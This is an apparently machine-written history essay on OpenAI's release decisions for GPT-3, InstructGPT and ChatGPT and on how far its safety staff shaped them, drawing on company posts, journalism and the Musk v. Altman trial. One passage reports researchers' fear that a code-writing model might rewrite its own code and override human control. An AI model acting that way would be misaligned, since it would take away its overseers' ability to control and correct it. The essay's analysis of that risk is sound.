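# How OpenAI decided to release GPT-3, InstructGPT and ChatGPT, and what its safety staff changed

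## OpenAI, its safety staff and its models before June 2020

OpenAI is an American artificial intelligence company that began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Between June 2020 and November 2022 it released three systems that write text. The first was GPT-3, offered as a service to software developers. In early 2022 InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained further to follow instructions, became the standard offering. ChatGPT, a free chatbot for the general public, followed at the end of that year. OpenAI's safety staff worked to reduce the harm its models might do. They analysed risks and wrote rules for customers, and some of them trained the models themselves. Much of what would shape their influence was in place before GPT-3's release, including who controlled the company and its experience of releasing an earlier model, GPT-2.

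### A nonprofit board over a company

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI says its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, and says its primary fiduciary duty is to humanity. That April, Jack Clark (2018), who led OpenAI's policy work, told a congressional committee that the Charter governs how the organisation approaches its mission.

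Much of the later argument about releases goes back to a fear OpenAI expressed in its Charter, that the last stage of AGI development could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project with compatible values came close to AGI first, it would stop competing and start helping. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. But OpenAI also committed itself to staying at the cutting edge, because it believed safety advocacy alone would not be enough. These commitments are in tension, since a laboratory that has to stay ahead adds to the race it fears. An employee could therefore cite the Charter either for holding a model back or for going ahead with it.

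Staying at the front of AI research cost more than OpenAI could raise as a nonprofit. In March 2019 the nonprofit set up a company, OpenAI LP, whose investors and employees could earn a return only up to a cap. The cap for the first investors was 100 times what they had put in, with anything above that going to the nonprofit (OpenAI, 2019). The nonprofit's board controlled the company. Three of the board's eight members worked at the company: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the chairman and chief technology officer; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other five were Adam D'Angelo, Holden Karnofsky, Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Tasha McCauley. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and only directors without one could vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. Formally, the board could overrule the company's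 managers about a release, but OpenAI announced no comparable power for its safety or policy staff.

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019 and became its exclusive cloud provider. OpenAI (2019) acknowledged that the most obvious way to cover its costs was to build a product, "but that would mean changing our focus". It planned instead to license some of its technology, with Microsoft as the preferred partner. Less than a year later, it launched a product, an API for its text generator. The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) compared the launch with OpenAI's founding promise of research "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The change also mattered for safety staff, who until then had worked in a laboratory without customers.

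### Language models, and two ways to release one

A language model is a program that predicts text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. Training compares this prediction with the word that actually follows, then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make that word slightly more probable. Repeating this over a huge body of text produces a model that can also write, by picking a likely next word, adding it to the text, and predicting again. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 8 million web pages. In May 2020, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters.

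A model with only this training is a base model. It continues whatever text it gets, whether or not the result is useful. Given a question, it may answer, or it may add more questions, as if completing an exam paper. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, calls predicting the next word "only a proxy" for what developers want. A base model also reproduces biases in its training text. When Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 openings such as "The detective was a" for 388 occupations, a male word was more likely than a female one to come next for 83% of them.

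Users can steer a base model by putting examples in the prompt, the text they give it. Somebody who wants a translation can type several English sentences with their French versions, then a new English sentence, and the model may continue the pattern. This leaves the model's parameters unchanged. Fine-tuning changes them by training the model further on a smaller, specialised collection of text, typically thousands of examples or more. For instance, OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews and could then generate reviews with a chosen star rating. Fine-tuning can make a model better at following users' instructions, but it can also adapt a model to produce spam or propaganda.

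A developer can release a language model by publishing its weights, which are the trained parameters, or by offering access through an application programming interface (API). Once the weights are published, anyone can run, copy and alter the model, and the developer cannot take it back. An API keeps the model on the developer's servers. Customers send text over the internet and receive text in return, which OpenAI (2020) summed up as "text in, text out". The developer can refuse customers or end their access, which was one of OpenAI's reasons for offering GPT-3 only through an API.

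### Alignment, policy, and trust and safety

"Safety staff" covers people with different jobs. Alignment researchers try to make a model do what people intend. Paul Christiano led OpenAI's alignment work from 2017 to 2021, according to *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026), in which Axios reported his return as a director of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. He ran the language model alignment team and led the research for an influential paper on learning from human preferences, according to *Paul Christiano*, a profile by METR, an AI evaluation group he once advised. He also did foundational work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a model towards outputs that people rate more highly. InstructGPT came out of this line of research.

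In 2020 Clark led OpenAI's policy researchers, who study misuse, social effects and the terms on which a model should be released. The credits of the GPT-3 paper list their contributions: Ariel Herbert-Voss analysed malicious use, Sandhini Agarwal measured bias, Girish Sastry and Amanda Askell ran the tests on human readers, and Gretchen Krueger edited the policy sections and probed them for weaknesses. Clark oversaw the analysis of ethical impacts and advised all five. The readers had difficulty telling GPT-3's news articles from human ones. Brown and colleagues were less worried about misuse. Professional threat analysts had told them of no discernible change in hostile operations since GPT-2, but Brown and colleagues suspected that more consistent and steerable models would eventually attract malicious actors.

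Trust and safety is the operational work of setting rules for users, spotting violations and acting on them. In March 2019 OpenAI had about 100 employees in three areas, which it called capabilities, safety and policy. It listed no trust and safety group, and it had few users to police because it had no product.

Dario Amodei's influence is hard to classify under these headings because he viewed releases as both a builder of models and a safety leader. He was vice president of research, and OpenAI (2020) described him as setting its research direction with Sutskever. He "designed and led" the GPT-3 project, according to its paper. But he had also led several teams working on long-term safety, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Dario Amodei*, and he co-signed the announcement that OpenAI would withhold GPT-2. One of the most senior people concerned about the risks of large language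 models was therefore in charge of building the largest one. This probably got those concerns a better hearing than an outside adviser could have.

Amodei left in December 2020. Commenters in the forum discussion *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*, drawing on Twitter posts and LinkedIn profiles, soon listed Clark, Askell and several of GPT-3's main researchers as having left too. Most of those listed went to Anthropic, the rival company that Amodei co-founded. Agarwal, Krueger and the policy researcher Miles Brundage stayed, and all three signed OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022). Only some of the safety staff of 2022 had been there when GPT-3 came out.

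### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI's approach to GPT-3 grew out of a smaller decision about GPT-2, which it announced on 14 February 2019 but declined to publish in full. In OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), Amodei, Clark, Brundage and four colleagues listed the uses they feared: misleading news articles, impersonation online, abusive or faked social media posts, and automated spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money). They feared that the model would make deception cheap to produce in bulk, even though it was unreliable. Even on familiar subjects such as Brexit, it wrote a reasonable sample only about half the time, and it sometimes described fires burning under water.

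The company called its decision an experiment and admitted it was not sure it was right. It also knew that other researchers could rebuild the model. It hoped that a delay would limit how many did so at first, and give the field time to discuss what to publish. By May it had settled on a staged release, meaning that it would publish a family of models in steps and look for harm between them. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, give the sequence. (OpenAI had at first put the two smallest sizes at 117 and 345 million parameters.)

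| Month in 2019 | Model published | Released with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | A technical paper |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes, and a first tool for detecting them |
| August | 774 million | A report on social impacts, and a template agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion (the full model) | An updated report |

While the larger models were still private, OpenAI shared them with outside researchers. Cornell University studied how readers respond to synthetic text, a terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute studied extremist uses, and groups at the universities of Oregon and Texas worked on bias and detection. Partners had to send OpenAI their manuscripts for a safety review 30 days before submitting them, and OpenAI could block publication only on safety grounds. OpenAI's staff also watched online forums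 with a history of disinformation and hate campaigns. They found discussion of misusing GPT-2, mostly among people with little technical skill, which had died down by mid-May.

OpenAI also reported less comforting results in an August post. In a Cornell study, 72% of one group of readers had judged GPT-2 articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had picked out some of the GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would. OpenAI said such findings made it more cautious, and released the 774-million-parameter model in the same post. Researchers at Middlebury later fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, a rate the company considered too low to rely on alone.

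OpenAI still published the full model on 5 November (The Next Web, *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?*, 2019). It said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far" and pointed to Cornell's credibility scores, where the full model got 6.91 out of 10 and the 774 million model, already public, got 6.72. Withholding the full model seemed to protect very little. But the 355 million model had scored 6.07, so the larger increase in credibility came with the August release of the 774 million model, and after that the remaining increase was bound to look small.

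Replication also weakened the case for waiting. By August, more than five groups had told OpenAI that they had reproduced GPT-2, and two researchers at Brown University published a similar model. By November, other developers had released larger models. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that secrecy no longer worked, since motivated people could rebuild the model anyway. OpenAI also wanted to give the field a complete example of a staged release. OpenAI (2024) later gave a simpler account, telling a US government agency that it had the confidence to publish because it had not observed significant misuse.

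That observation is limited evidence. OpenAI's staff were watching public forums, where state agencies and skilled criminals do not announce their plans, and for most of the nine months the full model was not available to abuse. One would expect little visible misuse if the original fear was exaggerated, but also if GPT-2 was too unreliable to be useful to criminals. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) records that the episode divided researchers and that some still supported staged release. OpenAI and Brundage, by then a former employee, still disagreed about its lesson in 2025.

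In the November report, Solaiman and colleagues expected that somebody would eventually build a public API for producing synthetic text at scale. They called this a substantial threat because an easy interface would let unskilled people do what had previously taken expertise. Seven months later, OpenAI launched its own API, with controls on who could use it and for what.

### The main decisions, 2020 to 2022

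- 11 June 2020: OpenAI offers GPT-3 through an API, in a private beta (a trial for selected users), and keeps the weights to itself.
- By September 2020: it requires a production review, a check of each customer's application before the application can go live.
- November 2021: it ends the waiting list for the API.
- January 2022: it makes InstructGPT the default model, the one customers get unless they choose another.
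- 30 November 2022: it launches ChatGPT as a "research preview", its label for a free, unfinished public release meant to gather feedback.

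## How to judge whether staff changed a decision

OpenAI had safety staff throughout these two and a half years, and several of them signed its announcements, but neither fact shows that they changed a release. A company can ask a policy researcher for her opinion and ignore it, or have her explain a choice its executives have already made. It can also adopt her idea mainly because it saves money. Judging her influence means comparing what the company did with what it would have done without her, which nobody can observe. The best available substitute is to distinguish the ways staff can affect a release and check which ones the evidence supports.

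### Five degrees of influence

From weakest to strongest, safety staff can affect a release in these ways:

| Degree | What staff do | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Public reasons | Explain or defend a choice that others have made | Their names on an announcement, and no trace of them before it |
| Consultation | Give advice that leaves the choice as it was | A memo or meeting before the decision, and a plan that stayed the same |
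| Design change | Alter what the company releases, to whom, or under what rules | An earlier plan that differs from the release |
| Delay | Move the release to a later date | An earlier target date, and an objection from staff that explains the change |
| Stop | Prevent the release | A serious proposal that the company dropped after staff objected |

This order reflects how much power staff had over the decision, not how much good they did. A two-week delay may protect nobody if the model and the rules stay the same, while a well-enforced ban on automated political posts could prevent real harm without delaying the release. Staff can also win on one point and lose on another, so it makes sense to judge each measure separately. Some of the people who signed the public explanation of the GPT-2 decision were senior enough to have helped make it.

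A historian working from announcements will see plenty of weak influence, because a company's public reasons are easy to find, but may miss some of the strongest. Companies rarely announce the products they have dropped, and a manager who expects an objection may never propose the product at all.

The scale only covers ways staff might restrain other people's plans, but they could also argue for a release. If alignment researchers' own method becomes part of the product, that is a design change, even if it makes the company more ready to launch.

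### Telling the degrees apart

The first question is who proposed the measure, and when. If a policy researcher recommended a rule in writing before executives adopted it, she did more than justify it publicly. Without a dated document, it is often hard to tell who proposed a measure, because several people can have the same idea. For example, a policy researcher, a lawyer or an engineer worried about the servers might propose a limit on spam.

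The next step is to find out who could block a launch. Someone whose approval is required has more power than someone who can only comment. Without a formal veto, OpenAI's safety staff would usually have had to persuade an executive. They would still have had some leverage, since employees can threaten to resign and a company may need them to finish the work. But that leverage depends on the person and the timing, and it seldom appears on an organisation chart.

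The judgement also depends on how the release differed from the plan as it stood before staff gave their advice. The comparison has to cover what the company did as well as what it wrote, because a ban that nobody enforces changes very little. A restriction that the company drops a month later also changes very little, unless most of the danger fell in that month.

Commercial interest is the hardest explanation to rule out. Keeping GPT-3's weights private let OpenAI cut off abusive customers, but it also let the company charge the others. Filtering insults from a chatbot protects both users and the brand. A measure is better evidence of staff influence if it cost the company sales, or if the company kept it after it became expensive. If competitors with no comparable staff did the same thing, ordinary business reasons were probably enough to explain it. The GPT-2 delay is fairly good evidence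 of staff influence because OpenAI had no product to sell in 2019, although the publicity had some value to the company.

Safety staff can deserve some credit for a rule that OpenAI also had a commercial reason to adopt. They may have introduced it a year before customers would have demanded it, or made it stricter. They then deserve credit for the extra year or the extra strictness, but not for the whole rule.

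### An invented example

Suppose a company plans to start selling a text generator on 1 March, with no limit on how much each customer can produce. In a memo to the head of product on 10 February, a policy researcher says she expects spammers to sign up and proposes limiting new customers to 10,000 words a day. The head of product agrees to the limit and keeps the launch date. In the launch announcement, which the researcher helps to write, the company presents the limit as a safety measure.

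She proposed the limit before the decision, so she did more than supply public reasons. The head of product could have refused, and she could not have overruled him. This looks like a clear design change, because customers had a limit that the original plan lacked, while the date stayed the same.

Now suppose the engineers had already asked for a limit of 50,000 words a day because the company was short of servers. The company would probably have set a limit for business reasons alone. The researcher lowered it from 50,000 to 10,000, which is still a design change, but a smaller one than the announcement implied. If the company later bought more servers and kept her limit, that would suggest it had accepted her argument about spam.

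Someone who had only the announcement would credit the researcher with the entire limit, while someone who had only the engineers' request would give her no credit. OpenAI's real decisions are hard to judge for the same reason, because each main source covers some parts of a decision well and leaves out others.

### What OpenAI published

OpenAI's own posts and papers are the best evidence of what it released, when, and under which rules. Its staff wrote most of them at the time, for readers who could check many of the details. They are much weaker evidence of who could refuse a release. OpenAI had customers, investors and regulators to reassure, and little reason to publish the options it had rejected or name the staff who had argued for them.

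Author credits are some evidence of who influenced a decision. The GPT-3 paper lists who worked on which analyses, and the signatures on OpenAI's 2022 post about misuse show that policy researchers endorsed its account. But a signature is evidence that someone worked on the text or agreed with it, not that they had a say in the release. A jointly signed post also tends to leave out disagreements among its signatories. Researchers sign more often than other employees, so the trust and safety workers who handled abuse from day to day may have changed how a rule worked without being named as authors.

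OpenAI's later accounts of its decisions deserve more caution than those it wrote at the time. For instance, when OpenAI explained the GPT-2 release in 2024, it left out most of the reasons it had given in 2019.

Former employees might have filled some of these gaps, but they were not always free to talk. In an April 2025 court filing, twelve of them accused Altman of lying to staff about his part in making departing employees sign lifelong non-disparagement agreements. A former employee's silence is therefore poor evidence that they had no complaints.

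### Two investigations by journalists

Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025) is a history of OpenAI and a critique of the industry around it. Because Hao interviewed about 260 people, her book includes accounts of internal arguments that the company's posts lack, some of them from people who lost those arguments. Her account of ChatGPT's launch is an important source for what employees expected.

OpenAI declined to cooperate with the book, so Hao often had to learn its leaders' reasons from other people, some of whom had fallen out with them. People who agree to talk to a critical journalist are also not a random sample of the staff. The book covers much more than OpenAI, so only some of the 260 people could have witnessed any one decision, and for a given meeting Hao may have had several participants or only one. She also has a thesis, reflected in her title, that the AI companies are empires.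 None of this makes her reporting wrong, but when a claim about a release rests on unnamed people's memories, a document that supports it is worth looking for.

In April 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published an investigation of Altman in *The New Yorker*, based on more than 100 interviews as well as memos by Sutskever and notes by Amodei. The memos and notes have an advantage over the interviews because their writers could not adjust them to fit later events, but each gives only one person's version. Sutskever wrote his memos in 2023 to make a case against Altman, whom he and other directors removed that year. Amodei's notes are closer to the early decisions, but he left OpenAI before InstructGPT's promotion and ChatGPT's release, so they can be first-hand evidence only about the release of GPT-3.

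According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), seven former OpenAI leaders, including Amodei, founded Anthropic. They benefit commercially if people believe OpenAI neglected safety, just as OpenAI benefits if people believe it didn't. The investigation is also mainly about Altman's honesty. An executive can be honest or dishonest with colleagues about a release whether or not it is safe, so evidence about his character doesn't settle who shaped it.

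### Musk v. Altman

The newest evidence comes from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, gave it about $38 million and left its board in 2018. He sued in 2024, first in a California state court and then, that August, in federal court, alleging that Altman and Brockman had turned a charity into a business for their own benefit. According to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*, he dropped his fraud claims days before the trial, leaving claims of breach of charitable trust, meaning misuse of assets given for a charitable purpose, and unjust enrichment. The trial was not about whether OpenAI had released its models safely, and the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, put the danger of human extinction from AI outside its scope.

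The trial opened in Oakland on 27 April 2026 and lasted three weeks. On 18 May a jury of nine took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The time limit was three years (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). The jurors answered only the questions about timing on the verdict form (The Decoder, *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss*, 2026). The jury was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict and dismissed the claims (AP, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026).

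So the court never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, let alone whether its staff had been right about the risks of a release. Both sides claimed more than the jury had found. WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* quotes OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, William Savitt, calling the verdict confirmation that the suit was a "hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor". Musk wrote that Altman and Brockman had undoubtedly enriched themselves "by stealing a charity" and that the only question was when.

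Musk announced on 19 May that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. A week later, Swift (2026) reported in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims* that his lawyers were preparing the appeal. It looked difficult from the start because appeals courts are reluctant to disturb findings of fact. Gonzalez Rogers observed that the date was a question of fact and that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury's answer. In Syracuse University College of Law's *He Took Too Long*, the law professor Shubha Ghosh says successful grounds for appeal are very rare in cases like this. Even if Musk won the appeal, it would first reopen the question of timing.

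The verdict did not end Musk's antitrust claims against OpenAI and Microsoft. In July he obtained an order that could lead the court to consider them, though the judge was sceptical of the claims, according to *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss* (Swift and Wilts, 2026). The claims concern competition between companies, so they too are unlikely to produce a ruling on how OpenAI handled safety.

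The testimony is still useful because witnesses spoke under oath and faced questions from the opposing side, unlike Hao's interviewees. The lawyers also put emails, diary entries and text messages into evidence, some written years before anyone expected a trial. But each side chose the exhibits and questions that suited its argument, and the trial was about money, promises and Altman's conduct, so a witness who knew a great deal about how a release was reviewed might never have been asked about it.

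What each witness was in a position to see matters as much as the oath:

- Musk had left before OpenAI released any of the three systems, and he founded a rival company, xAI, in 2023. He has no first-hand knowledge of how staff influenced the releases.
- Altman and Brockman took part in the decisions, but had their reputations to defend. Brockman also disclosed that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion.
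- Tasha McCauley was a director throughout, while Helen Toner joined the board in 2021, after GPT-3's release. Both voted to remove Altman in 2023 and lost their seats when he returned. They could describe what the board knew, including about ChatGPT, better than what happened among the staff.
- Mira Murati, a former chief technology officer, worked at OpenAI through all the releases. In a video deposition she accused Altman of deceiving senior leaders and "creating chaos", but acknowledged that she had wanted him to stay as chief executive. That makes her criticism harder to put down to hostility.

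Several of these sources can agree because they all rely on the same person. A former executive might talk to Hao, then to Farrow and Marantz, and later testify, and her one recollection would appear in three places. A claim is more reliable if a document from the time supports it, or if it embarrasses the person making it. An admission by OpenAI that it had ignored a warning would be stronger evidence than the same charge from Musk, and praise for OpenAI's caution would be more convincing from Amodei than from Altman.

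## What the groups inside OpenAI disagreed about

Accounts of OpenAI in these years usually divide its employees into camps. Hao's *Empire of AI* describes three, which she calls clans: exploratory researchers, safety researchers and startup builders. According to a summary of the book on Pedro Doria's wiki, they had incompatible ideas of OpenAI's purpose.

| Group | What it wanted | View of deployment | People who fit |
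|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory research | More capable models | Mixed: products could pay for experiments, but also compete with them for computing power | Sutskever, at least until 2020 |
| Safety | Protection against extreme risks, above all from models that people cannot control | Test thoroughly before outsiders use a model | Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela |
| Startup, later Applied | Products, users and momentum | Release early under OpenAI's control, and learn from use | Altman, Brockman and, by her job, Murati |

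Some of these placements are better supported than others. Hao names the Amodeis as members of the safety clan. She links Altman and Brockman to the startup side because of their careers. Neither was an AI researcher. Altman had run the startup incubator Y Combinator, and Brockman had been an early engineer at the payments company Stripe. The explorers' view of deployment is partly inferred from their interests, and Sutskever's place among them is partly inferred from his belief that existing techniques would produce intelligent behaviour if OpenAI applied them on a much larger scale.

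Altman said publicly that OpenAI needed all three clans and could combine them. According to *Gods and Demons*, a later chapter of Hao's book, many people were unsure where his loyalty lay because they had seen him sympathise with both caution and speed. Hao's more charitable sources thought that, as chief executive, he had the tough job of representing everybody.

Applied was a department, unlike the other groups. OpenAI created it under Murati to build the API and work out how to make money from it, and everyone else became Research by default. The organisation chart therefore grouped alignment researchers with the explorers, although some alignment researchers feared the explorers' work on capabilities.

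### What a release could teach

Hao set out the startup side's reasoning in Big Think's *The chaos inside OpenAI*, an interview from late 2023. That side argued that releasing models one after another lets people get used to the technology and gives institutions time to adapt, while holding them back would eventually leave the public unprepared for a far more powerful model. It also argued that sales fund research, including safety research. In the quarrel over the API, Applied's leaders argued that giving outsiders controlled access was the safest way to learn how GPT-3 would behave in the real world.

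Safety researchers thought this was backwards. They wanted OpenAI to test a model, adjust it and try to foresee its effects before considering a release. They saw releasing an insufficiently tested model as the danger they were trying to prevent.

Both sides could accept that users find faults that a laboratory misses, but they disagreed about which faults OpenAI could safely leave for users to find. If a customer uses an API to produce spam, the company can notice, close the account and write a better rule before much harm is done. If a model causes harm that nobody can reverse, the company learns of the fault too late. Two people who agreed about everything GPT-3 had done so far could therefore reasonably disagree about an early, controlled release if one mainly expected spam and the other expected a catastrophe.

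Product-minded employees were thrilled to discover that GPT-3 could write computer code, while safety researchers saw another step towards systems that could speed up their own development. According to SuperSummary's study guide to *Empire of AI*, the researchers worried that a program able to write effective code might rewrite its own and override human control. GPT-3 came nowhere near doing that. The worry makes more sense when applied to its successors and to the habits OpenAI would form before building them.

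An accident had given those who were worried more concrete evidence. RLHF turns people's ratings into a numerical reward for training the model. OpenAI accidentally reversed the sign of that reward, so training pushed the model towards the outputs people liked least, and it became grotesquely offensive. Many employees saw this as a small but disturbing sign of how little control they had. It was also an ordinary bug, and the startup side could fairly have replied that people find bugs by running systems.

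Fear was also a reason to move faster. OpenAI's leaders cited China, Russia and North Korea when they argued for speed and for keeping the most advanced models in American hands. Employees increasingly compared their work to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. People could use the same sense of danger to argue for tighter secrecy, a delayed release or a larger model.

### Where the labels come from

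The best-known versions of this division come largely from one reporter, Hao. In a November 2023 interview with Hendrix (2023), *The Saga at OpenAI*, she described one faction excited by commercial products and another that had joined because a nonprofit could still "slam the brakes". They were discussing an article she had written with Charlie Warzel for The Atlantic, which drew on ten current and former employees. She told Big Think about a techno-optimist camp and an existential-risk camp, and said she was describing the extreme form of each. Her book describes the three clans and uses the nicknames "Doomers" and "Boomers". These accounts corroborate one another less than they seem to, because the same journalist gathered the evidence for all of them.

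Altman reportedly called groups inside OpenAI "tribes" in a 2019 email to staff. The wording is unconfirmed without the email, and the word alone wouldn't show which groups he meant or who belonged to them.

Another email, which Altman sent to the board in November 2019, is better evidence of a division that year. Keach Hagey and Berber Jin of The Wall Street Journal quote from it in a 2026 article that To Vima reprinted. Altman had agreed to make Amodei vice president of research, and told the directors that Amodei had agreed in return "not to denigrate projects he doesn't believe in that others want to bet on". Altman would hardly have needed such a promise if his senior staff had only had different specialities. But the email is about which research to back and doesn't mention when to release a model.

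In a late 2019 strategy memo, Altman wrote that OpenAI had to be first in technical results, computing power, money and "preparation", by which he meant safety, security and the institution's resilience. The memo is consistent with Altman trying to hold the groups together, but it gave safety staff no way to settle conflicts between preparation and the other three goals.

Other reporters have described a similar split, mostly at a later date. Fortune (2024) reported that Murati, as chief technology officer, often had to settle arguments between "safety-first researchers" and a "more gung-ho commercial team". Its example was GPT-4o, a 2024 model that staff had nine days to test for safety. This supports the view that the conflict lasted, but it is poor evidence of how any release went between 2020 and 2022.

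### Safety staff disagreed with one another

*Gods and Demons* describes Amodei as in favour of speeding up the development of AI while holding back its adoption, and he led the GPT-3 project on that basis. OpenAI was therefore not neatly split between one group building models and another trying to stop it. In Hao's account, Amodei insisted on using all ten thousand chips of Microsoft's new supercomputer at once, while some OpenAI researchers would have preferred to increase the size of the models more gradually.

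He believed that somebody would build very powerful AI in any case. If larger language models were the fastest route to it, he argued, a careful laboratory should get there first and use its lead to make the models safe before releasing them. Hao rejects the premise that somebody would have built it anyway. She thinks OpenAI's path depended on its particular founders, investors and access to computing power, and that nobody else was bound to take it.

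Even if the premise is right, a lead gives a laboratory time for safety work only if the laboratory waits, and the person who builds the model may not decide when to sell it. Amodei could direct the training of GPT-3, but once the model existed, Applied had something to sell, and he had to argue for restraint against the prospect of revenue.

Safety researchers also needed strong models for their own work. Amodei told Hao in 2019 that he wanted a language model good enough for people to discuss human values with it and give it feedback. RLHF and code generation began as safety projects, as did the research on scaling laws, which describe how a model's performance improves with more data, parameters and computing power. According to *Gods and Demons*, many of the Doomers later felt that OpenAI had co-opted this work for ends they opposed, and they blamed Altman. Some of that blame seems misplaced,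 because a method that makes a model do what people ask was always likely to make it easier to sell.

Other safety staff saw careful release as part of their work. Brundage, who later headed policy research, had helped with the staged release of GPT-2 and stayed when Amodei left, but he did not think OpenAI should release whatever it could. In 2025, after he had left, he accused the company of "rewriting history" about GPT-2 in its new post on safety. Fortune (2025) reports that he objected to the post because it pushed OpenAI towards releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. He was closer to Amodei than to Altman on who should carry the burden of proof, but probably closer to OpenAI's later policy on whether the public should have access in stages.

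The safety clan was also narrower than the safety staff as a whole. Hao told Big Think that OpenAI's idea of safety had centred on extreme risks and had historically given less weight to harms such as discrimination. But policy researchers had measured gender, racial and religious bias in GPT-3. Someone who worried about biased text in a customer's product might accept the launch date if OpenAI added a rule or a filter, which might seem almost irrelevant to someone who worried about uncontrollable AI.

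### The split of 2020

Amodei, his sister and nearly a dozen colleagues left around the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic. Hao attributes the break to disputes over how and when to commercialise GPT-3, and whether to wait for more safety research. Farrow and Marantz, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16*, trace part of it to 2019. Amodei had given Altman a ranked list of safety demands for the Microsoft deal. The first was the Charter's promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival and help it instead. Altman agreed. As the deal was closing in June, Amodei found a provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from merging with anyone. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," he recalled. Amodei says Altman denied that the provision existed until Amodei read it aloud. Altman says he does not remember this.

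Hagey and Jin describe a more personal conflict, over power and credit. Amodei resented being left out of a meeting with Barack Obama and thought that Altman played down his role. He and his sister Daniela kept Brockman off the language project. In 2020 Altman accused the siblings of encouraging colleagues to send the board negative feedback about him, which they denied. Brockman wrote a review accusing Daniela of creating bureaucratic processes to get her way. When Altman went to Amodei's house to ask him to stay, Amodei said that he would have to report directly to the board if he stayed, and that he could not work with Brockman. A 2023 news report that Willison quotes in *Before Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Board Was Divided and Feuding* cites three people who said that Amodei's group had also asked the board to push Altman out, and left when that failed.

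Ambition and safety are compatible explanations here. A direct line to the board would have raised Amodei's status and let him bypass Altman to take an objection to a release to the directors, who included his brother-in-law, Holden Karnofsky. In his last weeks at OpenAI, he wrote a memo contrasting "market" companies, which try to improve the world by selling products, with "public-good" companies, which do safety research and address the dangers and opportunities of AGI. He thought the ideal mix was 75% public good and 25% market, so the disagreement was partly about the proportions and who would set them.

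### Applied after Amodei

The cautious side lost influence as well as staff through the departures. A vice president of research who could keep a co-founder off a project could also make a launch awkward, particularly when his own team had built the model. His successors would not necessarily have the same standing. According to the summary on Pedro Doria's wiki, the exit weakened internal resistance to commercialisation, and OpenAI's research plan for 2021 was to use more computing power, use it more efficiently, and improve its data with the help of customers' interactions and RLHF. A product would therefore supply training data as well as income, which gave researchers their own reason to want one in use.

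*Gods and Demons* describes new recruits refilling OpenAI's safety staff in 2021 and 2022. Many came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good and counts runaway AI among the gravest threats. By one set of estimates, funding for AI safety research linked to the movement exceeded $100 million in each of those years, after averaging less than half that over the previous seven. Users of online forums encouraged people to join laboratories that seemed to need watching. OpenAI therefore had a growing number of employees worried about AI's dangers while it was committing itself to products.

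The larger change in the workforce came too late to explain the three releases. Fortune (2024) reported in May that hundreds of people had joined since ChatGPT's launch, often from product, sales and marketing, while earlier employees tended to come from AI research or safety. When OpenAI decided to launch ChatGPT, its staff were still mostly from those earlier backgrounds.

### Testimony that fits the picture badly

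Murati ran the startup side's department, yet became one of Altman's sharpest critics under oath. In her deposition for Musk's lawsuit, she said Altman would tell two people contradictory things, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust among top executives* (2026). She also accused him of setting executives against one another. Peters (2026) reported for The Verge that she described her criticism as "completely management related". She did not present it as a conflict between cautious and commercial staff.

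Her best-known example still involved safety. She testified that Altman had falsely told her OpenAI's legal department had exempted a new model from review by the Deployment Safety Board, the panel that examined some releases. The model was probably GPT-4 Turbo, released after ChatGPT, since Musk's lawyers accused Altman of releasing it without a review. She may have objected to being misled without thinking the model dangerous. But safety reviews depend on executives being honest about when they are required, so a management failure can weaken them even if nobody involved opposes safety work.

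Rosie Campbell's testimony seems at first to fit Hao's account better. Campbell had worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, which studied the risks of AGI and how to reduce them. Musk's lawyers called her as a witness, and she told the jury that during her time there the company had shifted its focus from research toward commercial products (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). She left after OpenAI told her in late 2024 that it would dissolve her team, and she said OpenAI's mission would be hard to achieve without that kind of work.

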